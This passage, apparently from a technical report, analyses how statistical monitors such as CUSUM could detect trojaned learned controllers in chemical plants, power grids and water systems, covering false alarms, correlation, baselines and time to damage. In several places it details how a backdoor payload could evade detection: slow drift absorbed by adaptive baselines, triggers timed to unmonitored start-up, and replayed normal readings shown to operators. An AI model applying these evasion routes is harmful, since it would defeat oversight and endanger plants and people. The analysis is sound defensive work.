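The entries marked "about" are extrapolated from the delays Cárdenas and colleagues report at half the final threshold, which are 1.8 hours for pressure and 2 hours for gas A. They found that delay grows in proportion to the threshold. Calculating the pressure delay directly gives much the same answer. A pressure reading that is 10% low is off by 270 kPa, so each sample adds about 266 to the sum, which reaches 10,000 after about 38 samples. That takes about 3.8 hours at one sample every six minutes, the interval that fits the reported delays. Cárdenas and colleagues say their settings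 detect attacks "within a couple of hours", which is somewhat optimistic for the smaller errors. They could use high thresholds because the process took at least ten hours to become unsafe.

With these thresholds, 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each produced no false alarms. If the runs represent continuous operation, these 40,000 simulated hours put the mean time to false alarm above roughly 18 months with 95% confidence. They may not be representative, because each run starts with the sums at zero and the allowances are barely above the average residual (0.065 against 0.0642 for the production rate). The sums therefore have almost no tendency to fall in normal operation, and over a year they could rise much higher than they do in 40 hours.

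Cárdenas and colleagues also tested an automatic response. When a sensor's sum passes its threshold, the system sends the controller the model's prediction instead of the reading. In the run with the halved pressure reading, the response began about 0.7 hours into the attack and kept the pressure safe. To test the effect of unnecessary responses, they cut all three thresholds to a tenth and repeated the 1,000 attack-free runs. This produced 220 false alarms, about one every seven and a half days. The highest pressure after a false alarm was 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in runs without alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues still regard the response as a stopgap until an operator takes over.

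This response could help against a trojan only if a false reading had fired the trigger. If the plant were really in the triggering state, an accurate prediction of that state would still contain the trigger. Similarly, the detector would register the false reading but normally not the payload.

### An experiment with falsified commands

Tests on falsified commands are much rarer. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019) simulates two connected tanks, with a pump that fills the upper one. The controller uses model predictive control, which plans a series of future commands at every step but carries out only the first. Each plan includes a forecast of the tank levels, which the monitor later compares with the measured levels.

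Chamanbaz and colleagues also forbid the controller to depart from its earlier forecast by more than 0.01, on a scale where a full tank is 1. The CUSUM's allowance is also 0.01, so the sum stays at zero when there is no noise or attack. In one simulation the attacker lowered a level reading, and in another the attacker added a false signal to the command sent to the pump. The test raised an alarm in both. They report no measured false-alarm rate, and they simulated each attack in only one scenario, apart from repeating the sensor attack with noise.

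The command attack moved the residual because the forecast used the untampered command. The added network in the attack by Younesi and colleagues would also move the residual. If the planning controller carried the trojan, its forecasts would already include the payload. The method could still work with a second, benign controller that only makes forecasts.

Chamanbaz and colleagues note that small false commands do no harm because the controller compensates for them, but a controller with an active trojan can't be relied on to do so.

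### CUSUM and chi-squared tests on power grids

Power grids are a common test case for these detectors. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb, 2025) compares CUSUM with the chi-squared test on a standard model grid with 39 nodes and 58 measurements. The attacker falsifies voltage and current readings and uses knowledge of the detector's settings to stay just below its threshold. The comparison therefore measures how far the attacker can distort the operators' picture of the grid without triggering an alarm, not how long detection takes.

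Without an attack, the error in the estimated grid state was about 0.3. Attacks that ignored the physical laws of the grid raised it to 1.3 under CUSUM and 1.56 under the chi-squared test. When the false readings also had to obey those laws, the error was 0.4 under CUSUM and 1.3 under chi-squared. CUSUM kept the error lower in both cases, as one would expect from a test that uses past data as well as the current reading.

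The size of the advantage is less certain. Albustami and colleagues aimed for one false alarm per 1,000 samples in both tests. They tuned CUSUM on recorded residuals and arrived at an allowance of 50.14, well below the 58 that the rule of Murguia and Ruths requires. If the residuals had followed the assumed distribution, the sum would have grown by nearly 8 per sample and passed its threshold of 116 about every 15 samples, so the real residuals were presumably smaller than assumed. But the chi-squared limit came from the assumed distribution, so it was probably looser than intended, which would have helped the attacker.

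A second experiment supports using separate sums. When the attacker falsified a single measurement, one combined CUSUM and 58 separate ones allowed similar errors. With 50 falsified measurements, the error reached about 2 under the combined test and 0.5 under the separate ones. The attacker could spread the change thinly across the combined score but had to keep each separate sum below its own threshold.

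Attacks must be detected much sooner in power grids than in chemical reactors. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) covers automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to keep the grid's frequency steady. In its example, a slowly growing error in the frequency measurement pushes the true frequency below the critical 59.5 Hz after 61.4 seconds, while the values in the control centre stay within their alarm limits. The paper plots detection time against false-positive rate and uses a limit of four standard deviations as a compromise between the two. This attack also falsifies measurements, but a trojan in the frequency controller could cause a similar drop with every measurement correct.

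### Detectors learned from data

Many plants have no accurate equations to describe them, so a defender may prefer to learn normal behaviour from records. Two designs from reinforcement learning research take opposite approaches. Their developers built them to notice unfamiliar conditions, and none of the tests below involved a trojan.

The first is PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and command. It scores each step by the size of the prediction error, which is a learned version of the residual.

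Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) proposed the second detector, DEXTER, as an alternative in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. DEXTER does not use the commands. For each sensor, it computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. Its random decision trees keep splitting the data until each point stands alone. Unusual points need fewer splits, so they score higher. DEXTER averages the scores over all sensors, and its extension DEXTER+C feeds the average into a CUSUM. Nasvytis and colleagues extended PEDM in the same way, as PEDM+C.

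The table shows average detection times in steps. Cartpole is a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A time near 200 means the detector almost never raised an alarm before the run ended.

| Change | Setting | DEXTER+C | PEDM+C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise becomes correlated over time | Pure noise series, no plant | 19.8 | 200.0 |
| Noise on the readings becomes correlated | Cartpole, strong noise | 14.9 | 199.1 |
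| Small offset added to the command | Cartpole | 44.0 | 200.0 |
| Large offset added to the command | Cartpole | 52.8 | 1.1 |

In the first two rows, the size of the noise stays the same and only its pattern over time changes. PEDM scores one step at a time, and each error on its own looks ordinary, so a CUSUM has nothing to accumulate. DEXTER measures the correlation within its window and takes 19.8 steps, which is respectable. If the correlation was 0.95, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use in their illustrations, a likelihood-ratio test designed for that exact change would need about nine steps at a similar false-alarm rate.

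A large offset in the command reverses the order in which the detectors react. The cart moves differently from the prediction at the next step, so PEDM+C reacts almost at once, while DEXTER+C reacts only after enough unusual readings have entered its window. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both detectors.

Some of the results are hard to explain by the window alone. The tests covered five kinds of fault on both Cartpole and Reacher, a simulated arm, each in a minor and a severe form. In eight of the ten pairs, DEXTER+C took longer to detect the severe fault than the minor one. For a large command offset on Reacher, PEDM separated normal from faulty steps almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, yet PEDM+C took 192 steps on average to detect it and so hardly ever raised an alarm in time.

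### The decision rule in DEXTER+C

The printed algorithm for DEXTER+C updates its sum as

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + A(t) − Ā)

where A(t) is the current score and Ā is its average in normal operation. There is no further allowance. In normal operation the sum therefore has no downward drift, and it wanders upwards like a random walk with a floor at zero. The average time until such a walk reaches τ is about (τ/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation of the score. Doubling the threshold makes false alarms four times as rare. With an allowance, the time grows exponentially with the threshold, and the short delays of CUSUM depend on this.

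The algorithm sets its threshold too low to keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per episode. For each recorded normal episode, it sums A(t) − Ā without resetting the sum to zero and notes the highest value. It then sets the threshold at the level that only 1% of these highest values exceed. In operation, the sum does reset, so it can start climbing from zero after every decline and reaches the threshold about twice as often. This raises the false-alarm rate to about 2% per episode.

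That error matters little in a game that ends after 200 steps, but a plant runs continuously. For episodes of that length and independent Gaussian scores, the rule gives a threshold of about 36σ. One false alarm in 100 episodes would suggest a mean time to false alarm of 20,000 steps, but in continuous running the mean is only about 1,300 steps, or 22 minutes at one sample per second. With the same threshold, an allowance of half a standard deviation would increase it to about 200 million years.

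An easy fix is to subtract an allowance as well as the average, and to set the threshold by running the actual test, resets included, on long continuous records. For one false alarm a year, the threshold is then 17.3σ, and a shift of one standard deviation takes 35 seconds to detect. Raising the threshold without adding an allowance is a poor alternative. For the same false alarm rate, the threshold would have to be about 5,600σ, and detecting the same shift would take 94 minutes. The average would also have to be extremely accurate. If Ā were too low by 1% of a standard deviation, the upward drift would cause a false alarm in about six days.

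DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each sensor and window. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) computes only the window's average and a measure of how closely the latest reading resembles the others. It needs about 600 times less computing and was about five percentage points more accurate on average. For a plant monitor, the reduced computing matters less than having two statistics that an engineer can plot and check.

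### Faults are not payloads

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) reports an independent comparison of 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, from landing a spacecraft to walking. The main results cover four faults, none of which alters the policy. Three corrupt the recorded readings. The fourth is a stuck actuator, where the log shows the command that the controller issued and not the one the actuator carried out.

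The table gives the mean delays for six of the detectors. Its third column is inferred from each detector's inputs, because the tests included no payload.

| Detector | What it models | Could it register a payload computed by the network? | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Next state, given state and command | No | 12.5 |
| STI | Successive states, without the command | Yes | 17.5 |
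| DEXTER | Short stretches of each reading | If the readings take an unusual course | 46.4 |
| Occupancy | How usual each pair of state and command is | If the pair is rare | 59.9 |
| DEXTER+C | DEXTER's score, accumulated | As for DEXTER | 131.8 |
| CUSUM on the readings | Shifts in the average of each reading | If an average shifts | 182.5 |

The ranking by speed is nearly the reverse of what a defender against trojans would want. PEDM was the fastest of the six detectors and is the only one that would not respond to a payload from the network. Mittag and colleagues point out that a model of transitions has nothing to flag when an agent moves into unfamiliar states through steps that are each predictable. They included the occupancy detector to cover this case, but none of their faults produced it, and adding occupancy to their own detector brought no benefit.

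STI is the most interesting entry because it learns how one state follows another while the normal controller is in charge. Its model therefore captures the controller's behavior as well as the physics, like the equations that Choi and colleagues fitted to drones and rovers. A payload changes that behavior, and so changes the transitions. STI leaves out the command, which makes detection about six steps slower than in the same detector with the command included. That delay is worth accepting for a defender who suspects the controller. STI also uses a second model that runs backwards in time. Mittag and colleagues found that the backward model had no measurable benefit in the version with commands, and they recommend using a forward model alone. A forward model without the command would be the natural choice for a plant, but they did not test one.

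None of these delays would hold at a plant's false-alarm rate. For most of the detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal steps exceed it, which at one step per second means three false alarms a minute. They set a stricter threshold for DEXTER+C, based on the highest sum in each normal episode. That accounts for part of its 131.8-step delay, so the delay does not prove that accumulating evidence slows detection.

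Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of evaluating such detectors. Many studies compare the steps after a fault with the steps before it in the same run, but a detector's score often drifts during a run even when nothing is wrong. When they marked an imaginary fault in normal runs, eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect it. Neither version of DEXTER did. Their remedy is to compare each faulty run with a normal run from the same starting point, at the same step. Plants also drift because of fouling, seasons and catalyst ageing, so a fair test there would also need matched periods of normal operation.

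### Waiting for the consequences

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) measured trojaned policies in *PolicyCleanse*. They studied games between two simulated figures in which certain movements by one player make the trojaned opponent fail, and compared the trojaned agent's cumulative reward after activation with a benign agent's. The rewards were similar at first and differed clearly only after about 40 steps. Their method searches for triggers before deployment and waits 50 steps before judging whether one has fired.

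Reward changes late because it records consequences. The agent's movements change first, then its balance, and its reward only when it falls behind or falls over. A monitor that runs a CUSUM on reward, as Chen and colleagues do for changing environments, is subject to that delay. The figure of 40 steps comes from reading a graph and has no false-alarm rate, so it is better evidence of the order of events than of the delay to plan for.

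A trojan's payload can even improve a plant controller's reward at first. The operating cost in the Tennessee Eastman process depends on how much gas escapes through the purge valve, so it is lowest when the pressure is as close as possible to the 3,000 kPa limit. A payload that slowly closed the valve would cut costs while the pressure rose towards that limit. A monitor on cost or reward should therefore raise an alarm for unexplained improvement as well as for losses.

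## False alarms under normal load variation

The delays calculated so far assume that trigger-free data keep the same distribution all year and that samples are independent. A working plant meets neither condition, because demand rises and falls, operators move set-points, and most readings closely resemble the previous one. These effects can make false alarms thousands of times more frequent, and every remedy has a drawback, usually slower detection of some payloads.

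### How normal operation moves the baseline

The CUSUM from the yearly-alarm example is designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation. If daily demand makes the signal's mean swing by one standard deviation either side of its average, the mean is more than half a standard deviation above its average for eight hours a day. The sum climbs during those hours, and the test raises a false alarm every day within about 15 minutes of the start of that period. A swing of 0.4 standard deviations is too small to make the sum climb on average, but around the daily peak it leaves so little downward drift that random fluctuations still cause an alarm nearly every day.

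Other changes are less regular. When an operator enters a new set-point, the controller's commands jump. Start-up takes the plant through temperatures and flows that never occur in steady running. Fouling gradually forces a valve further open to do the same work, and cleaning reverses this within a day.

A good controller compensates for many of these disturbances by changing its commands, so they barely affect the sensor readings but show up in the commands, which a trojan monitor is likely to watch. Bin Shams, Budman and Duever (2010), in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques with application to the Tennessee Eastman Process*, used this effect to find faults in a simulated chemical plant. One fault was a small step in a feed's temperature. The controller held the reactor temperature steady by changing the flow of cooling water, so they ran a CUSUM on the cooling-water command. The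 CUSUM raised an alarm after about 127 hours. This was a correct detection of a fault, but it would be a false alarm for a trojan monitor.

In the same simulations, when Bin Shams and colleagues retuned a controller to reveal a sticking valve sooner, the normal variance of its command also rose. A baseline recorded before such an update no longer describes the controller's normal behavior. In the yearly-alarm example, with the threshold calibrated to exactly one false alarm a year, a 20% rise in the signal's standard deviation would produce a false alarm about every four days.

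Comparing each command with a reference policy removes much of the variation due to load, because the reference responds to the same load. The reference error remains, and it can differ between winter and summer or between products.

### What correlation does to the threshold

Even under constant load, successive readings are correlated. The simplest model is a first-order autoregression,

x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + noise

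where φ is the correlation between one reading and the next. Over a long stretch, the sum of such readings has (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times the variance of a sum of independent ones. For φ = 0.9, that factor is 19.

Autocorrelation greatly shortens a CUSUM's mean time to false alarm because that time grows exponentially with the threshold h. It grows roughly as e^h for independent readings, but only as e^(h/19) when φ = 0.9. A threshold of 17.3 guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least a year for independent readings, but when φ = 0.9 it gives a false alarm after four or five minutes on average.

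The engineer can restore the yearly false-alarm rate by multiplying the threshold by 19, to 328. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum still climbs by half a unit per second, so it now takes about 11 minutes to reach the threshold instead of 35 seconds. Calibrating the threshold by simulation would cut the delay to roughly eight minutes.

| Correlation φ | Factor on the threshold | Delay for a one-deviation shift |
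|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 35 seconds |
| 0.5 | 3 | 104 seconds |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 minutes |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 minutes |
| 0.99 | 199 | 1.9 hours |

At one sample per second, a signal with φ = 0.9 has a time constant of about ten seconds. Many plant signals are much slower. For a temperature with a time constant of ten minutes, detecting the same shift would take about six hours, even with a well-calibrated threshold.

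The alternative is whitening, the correction described earlier for reference errors, which subtracts the part of each value that the previous one predicts. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, point out that whitening reduces the problem to the textbook case with independent data, as long as φ stays the same after the change.

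At φ = 0.9, detection after whitening again takes about 11 minutes rather than 35 seconds, because correlated readings carry less information than independent ones and no processing can recover the difference. The information rate is a nineteenth of its value for independent readings, as it was for the reference errors.

Whitening lets the engineer use the standard threshold formula again, but it depends on an accurate value of φ. If the true value is 0.9 and the engineer uses 0.85, enough correlation remains to raise the false alarm rate from one a year to roughly two or three a day.

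Polunchenko and Raghavan also studied changes that affect φ, and found that for a given shift, detection is slowest at a particular value of φ after the change. In the one-variable plant from earlier sections, the benign controller gives φ = 0.4, and a payload that adds 0.5 to every command takes about 138 seconds to detect from the whitened readings. If the payload also tightens the feedback so that φ falls to 0.2, detection takes about 190 seconds. A payload that only slackens the feedback raises φ without changing the average reading. If φ rises to 0.8, a test designed for that change would take about 78 seconds to detect it, while a test for a shift in the mean might take far longer.

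### Five exceedances in a row

Some monitors replace the running sum with a simpler rule. BehaviorGuard, for example, raises an alarm after five consecutive scores above the 95th percentile. If scores are independent and arrive once a second, this happens by chance about every 39 days.

Now suppose that a score above the limit is followed by another with probability 0.8. Scores still exceed the limit 5% of the time, but they do so in runs that last five seconds on average, so a new run starts about every 100 seconds. The chance that a run reaches five scores is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The rule therefore produces a false alarm about every four minutes, about 14,000 times as often as it would if the scores were independent. Gaussian readings with φ of about 0.97 are this persistent, which is not unusual for a plant sampled every second.

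Requiring a longer run of exceedances reduces false alarms much less when exceedances tend to persist. Each additional exceedance required makes false alarms 20 times rarer if scores are independent, but only 1.25 times rarer if one exceedance follows another with probability 0.8.

### Baselines that follow the plant

For disturbances that the monitor can measure, such as feed rate or outdoor temperature, the baseline can vary with the load. The monitor then compares each command with what is normal at the current load, such as a feed rate of 80%. The controller must not be able to influence the load measurement. If the monitor calculated a heater's load from its steam consumption, a payload that opened the steam valve would raise the apparent load, and the open valve would then match the baseline.

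When the load follows a timetable, a detector can use the time in place of a load measurement. *Quickest Change Detection in Statistically Periodic Processes with Unknown Post-Change Distribution* (Oleyaeimotlagh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives each time slot in a repeating cycle its own baseline density and uses that slot's likelihood ratio. The detection delay then depends on the information rate averaged over the cycle. The paper applies its methods to road traffic and heart recordings, not plants. Its theory assumes independent samples, so plant data would also need whitening.

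Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues also consider changes that affect only some slots, when those slots are unknown. Suppose a payload acts for one busy hour a day and shifts a whitened signal by 0.06 standard deviations. That hour yields about 6.5 units of evidence, short of the 17.3 needed for an alarm. A test designed for a constant shift loses this evidence within about an hour after the payload stops. A test for that hour alone carries its sum over to the next day and raises an alarm on the third day. Since the hour is unknown, their test averages over the possibilities, which requires somewhat more evidence.

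Narrow time slots need a lot of data. A daily cycle sampled every second has 86,400 slots, and a year of records contains only 365 examples of each. Separating the data by weekend and season leaves even fewer examples per slot, so in practice an engineer would fit a smooth curve across neighbouring slots.

Separate models for start-up, full load, reduced load and each product grade each need enough trigger-free records to estimate the mean accurately. Suppose an operating mode has only one hour of such records, sampled every second with φ = 0.9. Those 3,600 readings fix the mean about as well as 190 independent ones, which leaves a typical error of 0.07 standard deviations. An error of that size, in the direction that makes false alarms more likely, cuts the mean time to false alarm from one year to about ten weeks. If a mode has no records, the monitor may raise false alarms, as TMT did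 on unfamiliar robot tasks. Switching the monitor off during start-up would avoid false alarms then, but an attacker who knew this could make start-up the trigger.

### Baselines that learn as they go

An adaptive baseline updates continually from recent data, so it can follow wear, fouling and the seasons without recalibration. It works well against abrupt attacks. A baseline with a one-day memory hardly moves in the 35 seconds or 11 minutes that a CUSUM needs to detect a one-deviation shift.

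A moving baseline can miss a slow payload because it follows a steady drift, trailing it by roughly the drift rate times the baseline's memory. If a payload pushes the mean up by one standard deviation a week, a baseline with a one-day memory trails it by only a seventh of a standard deviation. A CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard deviation treats that gap as normal, so the attacker can move the plant as far as they like at that rate.

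The engineer can limit the damage by also comparing the moving baseline with the one recorded at commissioning, but this comparison has to tolerate a full season of legitimate drift, so an attacker can shift the baseline by the same amount. Suspending updates whenever the CUSUM statistic is high protects against payloads that have begun to raise it, but here the statistic stays low throughout. A better safeguard may be to recalibrate only at known events, such as maintenance or a controller update, and to have someone review the difference, because an update can also introduce a trojan.

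### Setting the threshold from real records

Formulas for the threshold need a model of the noise, and the model may be wrong. An engineer can instead set the threshold from trigger-free records. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) describes such a procedure for counts whose distribution and correlation are unknown. It uses a block bootstrap:

1. Cut the normal record into blocks of consecutive samples.
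2. Draw blocks at random and join them into long artificial records.
3. Run the CUSUM on these records and measure the average time to a false alarm.
4. Adjust the threshold and repeat until the average reaches the target.

Because each block preserves the order of its samples, the artificial records keep the short-term correlation that shuffling single samples would destroy. Blocks have to be much longer than the time over which the signal's samples stay correlated. For a plant with a daily cycle, whole-day blocks are a natural choice.

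The method cannot reproduce conditions that are missing from the record. If a plant has one hard frost every five years, a one-year record probably contains none, in which case the artificial years assembled from it won't either. Long real records are also the only direct check on a low false-alarm rate. To be 95% confident that the mean time to false alarm exceeds one year, an engineer needs about three years of trigger-free operation without an alarm, and any controller update in that period arguably means starting the count again.

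### Telling a disturbance from an attack

An alarm is less of a burden if the monitor can also indicate its cause. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (Iturbe, Camacho and colleagues, 2016) tested this on the full Tennessee Eastman simulation, which has 41 measured variables and 12 that the controllers adjust. The test used a disturbance and an attack that look almost the same. The disturbance is a failure in the supply of reactant A, while in the attack someone on the network between controller and plant replaces the valve command and shuts off the same feed. In both cases, the measured flow of A collapses and the plant eventually shuts itself down.

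Iturbe and colleagues used multivariate statistical process control. They built a principal component analysis model from 30 normal runs to summarise how the variables normally move together. One chart tracks unusual movement within that pattern, and another tracks departures from it. Three consecutive points above the 99% limit on either chart raise an alarm, and a further calculation shows which variables contributed most. They simulated each scenario ten times.

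The analysis covered the readings and commands both as the controller sees them and as they appear at the plant's end of the network.

| Scenario | What stands out at the controller | What stands out at the plant | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of A fails | Low flow of A | Low flow of A | Almost immediate |
| Attacker shuts the valve for A | Low flow of A | The valve command | Almost immediate |
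| Attacker sets the flow reading to zero | Low flow of A | High flow of A and an open valve | Almost immediate |
| Attacker blocks new valve commands | Nothing clear | Nothing clear | Almost an hour |

The first three scenarios looked alike in the controller's data. The plant's data separated them, because an attack on the network makes the plant's data disagree with the controller's. Blocked commands were harder to diagnose because the valve stayed at its last normal position.

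This is evidence about attacks on communications. A trojan inside the controller would send its harmful command openly, so both versions of the command would agree, as they do when the supply fails. An engineer comparing the two would therefore suspect a disturbance, but could still distinguish it from a trojan by asking what the controller ought to have done. A benign controller that loses its supply of A opens the valve further, while a trojaned one might close it.

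Iturbe and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but they recorded a sample about every 1.8 seconds. At that rate, three points in a row above the 99% limit would occur about every 21 days on each chart if the points were independent. If each point above the limit had an 80% chance of being followed by another, such runs would occur about every 23 minutes.

A defender can also require two tests to trigger before the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose each test triggers falsely about once a day, independently of the other, and the monitor raises an alarm only when both trigger within ten minutes of each other. The monitor would then raise a false alarm about every 72 days. If one in ten false triggers had a cause that affected both tests, such as a sudden change of load, the interval would drop to about nine days.

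Whether requiring two signals to agree helps depends on which signals are used. In the one-variable plant, a payload changes the gap between command and reference but not the issued-command residual, while a load change affects only the residual. Requiring both to change would therefore suppress the alarm for a payload. The monitor can instead alarm on a command gap without a matching disturbance in the residual. Alternatively, it can pair the command gap with the residual computed from the reference command, since a payload changes both. Detection then depends on the slower of the two signals and takes about three minutes in that plant instead of 35 seconds.

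Merging signals into one score is different from requiring them to agree, and it can greatly slow detection. When Bin Shams and colleagues combined three CUSUMs into a single statistic, the average time to detect random variation in a feed temperature rose from 8 to 276 hours.

### False-alarm rates on real data

The most detailed measurements of false alarms come from drinking water systems. They concern contamination detectors and involve no learned controller or trojan, but the data include the pump changes, seasons and failing sensors that simulations tend to leave out. For the *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluated five detectors using a year of data from six monitoring stations. Developers tuned their software on the first three months, and the agency tested it on the rest, with simulated contamination added to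 copies of the data.

Across all detectors and stations, there were 0.91 invalid alerts per station per day, or about 330 per station per year. The agency's reviewers attributed 70% of them to normal variability, often a change in pumping or valves, and 22% to sensor problems. Rates at individual stations ranged from 0.20 to 3.88 a day. The station with the highest rate produced two-thirds of all the invalid alerts, even though only three of the detectors ran there. Excluding that station, normal variability accounts for 46% of invalid alerts.

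The detectors detected 63% of the simulated contamination events. ana::tool produced the fewest invalid alerts, 0.12 a day, and detected 45% of events. Event Monitor produced the most, 2.41 a day, and detected 78%. The two ran on largely different stations, so their results aren't directly comparable, but EPA found that settings with fewer invalid alerts generally also detected fewer events.

Raising a detector's threshold sometimes led to few missed detections. At one station, it cut invalid alerts from a detector called CANARY from 200 to 84 and lost only two of 85 detections. CANARY's score tends to jump straight from near zero to its maximum, so most real events easily cleared the higher threshold, but a slow payload might not.

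These rates are probably worse than a well-run plant would see. The agency chose stations for their complicated water quality, and developers could not adjust their software after submitting it. The tuning and test data also came from different seasons, a mismatch that would also affect any plant monitor with a short baseline.

### How many alarms operators can handle

EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) reports on a live deployment in Cincinnati, where CANARY analysed 69 data streams from 15 stations around the clock. The system produced 154 alerts in the first month of the evaluation and 19 in the last, after improvements to the sensors and the software. The final rate is about one alert per station every 24 days.

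No contamination occurred during the evaluation. Real incidents of unusual water quality made up 5% of the alerts, so operators checked about 19 other alerts for each real incident. Routine investigations took a median of 4.5 minutes. Full investigations, which staff practised in drills, took between two and just over three hours.

*Optimizing alert occurrence in the Cincinnati contamination warning system* reports that the utility found about one alert a day across the whole system acceptable and that staff investigated nearly all of them. It also warns that too many invalid alerts undermine confidence. One alert a day is a reasonable working limit for a plant too, though its operators may have many other alarms to handle.

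A plant must divide that budget among all its monitored loops. The table shows the workload from 200 loops if each behaved like the theoretical example or like an average water station, assuming each alarm takes 4.5 minutes.

| False alarms per loop | Total per day | Operator time per day |
|---|---|---|
| One a year, as in the theory | 0.5 | 2.5 minutes |
| One every 24 days, as in Cincinnati after tuning | 8.3 | 38 minutes |
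| 0.91 a day, as in the EPA challenge | 182 | 13.7 hours |

To keep the total to one false alarm a day, the 200 loops can each average no more than one every 200 days. Cincinnati's tuned system would produce false alarms at eight times that rate.

In theory, a much stricter false-alarm target adds little detection delay. Allowing only one false alarm a year across the whole plant requires a mean time to false alarm of 200 years for each loop. That raises ln T from 17.3 to 22.6 and the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 35 to 45 seconds, or from 11 to 14 minutes when φ = 0.9. But no plant has 200 years of records to calibrate against, and over that long, false alarms would come mainly from events the baseline does not describe.

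Those events also tend to affect many loops at once. A cold snap or a trip in the steam supply could set off dozens of monitors within minutes, so a tolerable daily average of false alarms can still include hours with more than an operator can handle. Simultaneous alarms are some evidence of a shared disturbance rather than a trojan, since one trojaned controller would normally disturb its own loop before its neighbours. Grouping them into a single alert would reduce the operator's workload, provided the alert records which loop moved first.

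## Whether the alarm comes before physical damage

An alarm prevents damage only if

detection delay + response time < time to damage

The detection delay and the time to damage both start when the trigger fires. The response time runs from the alarm until the learned controller no longer controls the valves. An operator has to notice the alarm, decide whether it is real and switch the controller off, which takes at least a minute and often several. A fallback controller, such as an older PID loop, can take over at the next control step. An independent safety shutdown has its own sensors and logic, and closes feeds or opens vents when a reading crosses a fixed limit. It doesn't need the monitor's alarm, so it can still act when the monitor misses the attack.

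Plants also respond to commands with a lag. *CPS* (Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2014) describes this lag by a dead time, during which nothing happens, and a time constant, which measures how fast the plant responds after that. If the dead time is two minutes, a monitor that reads the commands can detect a payload during those two minutes, while a monitor that reads the plant's response has no evidence yet. The plant also goes on responding to the payload for two minutes after the fallback controller has taken over. The last useful moment to intervene is therefore at least two minutes before the plant would reach its limit, and the time to damage ends at that moment.

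### A worked time budget

Take an invented plant in which harm accumulates in proportion to the payload, so that a shift of d standard deviations in the monitored signal causes damage after 300/d seconds. With one independent sample per second and one false alarm a year, the delay formula gives 34.5/d² seconds for a CUSUM designed for that shift. The operator needs 60 seconds to respond. The alarm comes in time if

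34.5/d² + 60 < 300/d

Multiplying by d² gives 60d² − 300d + 34.5 < 0, which holds for d between about 0.12 and 4.9. The table shows checks at both ends of this range, with all times in seconds.

| Shift d | Time to damage | CUSUM delay | Delay plus response | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 3,450 | 3,510 | −510 |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 863 | 923 | 577 |
| 1 | 300 | 34.5 | 94.5 | 205.5 |
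| 4 | 75 | 2.2 | 62.2 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 61 | −11 |

Halving the shift doubles the time to damage but quadruples the detection delay, so a payload that causes a small enough shift always does its damage before the monitor can detect it. When the shift is very large, the monitor detects the payload almost at once, but the damage is done before the operator can respond.

The response time limits how large a shift can be for the alarm to come in time to prevent damage. If the operator took 4.5 minutes to respond, the median for a routine investigation in the Cincinnati water system, the alarm would come in time only for shifts between 0.13 and 0.98. If the response took more than 11 minutes, no alarm would come in time. A fallback controller that took over within one second would raise the upper limit to almost 150.

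Correlation between samples raises the lower limit on the shifts the monitor can stop. With φ = 0.9, evidence accumulates 19 times more slowly. If the payload builds up gradually, the 60-second response is then too late for every size of shift. If the payload starts abruptly, the jump at the first triggered step supplies extra evidence, and the monitor can stop shifts between about 1.8 and 4.9.

### When something caps the harm

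In some plants, harm accumulates only up to a limit. A hot vessel loses heat faster as it gets hotter, and other controllers may counteract the payload. Suppose that in the same plant, accumulated harm decays with a time constant of ten minutes. A shift of less than 0.5 then never causes damage. A shift of 1 causes damage after 416 seconds instead of 300, but a shift of 5 does so after 63 seconds instead of 60. The range of payloads that the operator can't stop in time now begins at about 5.1, and every smaller payload is either harmless or stopped in time. The trojaned controller cannot supply this feedback, so the limit has to come from the physics or from equipment that the attacker doesn't control.

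A safety shutdown mainly helps against large payloads. Without the decay, the plant reaches 80% of the damaging level after 240/d seconds, where d is the shift. An interlock that trips at that level and needs two seconds to act prevents damage for every shift below 30. The monitor is then useful for avoiding an expensive trip, which it can do for shifts between about 0.15 and 3.9. The interlock protects only against harm that appears in a reading it measures. A payload that wears out a valve or slowly ruins a catalyst may never push a reading past its limit.

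Safety systems must also be out of the attacker's reach. Krotofil and Cárdenas (*Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, 2013) warn that a reactor could explode if an attacker can change the safety limit or block the safety system's communications. They also built an attack in which the control hardware replays recorded normal readings to the operator's screen while the real pressure rises. An operator who tries to confirm an alarm on that screen would conclude that the alarm was false.

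### From milliseconds to days

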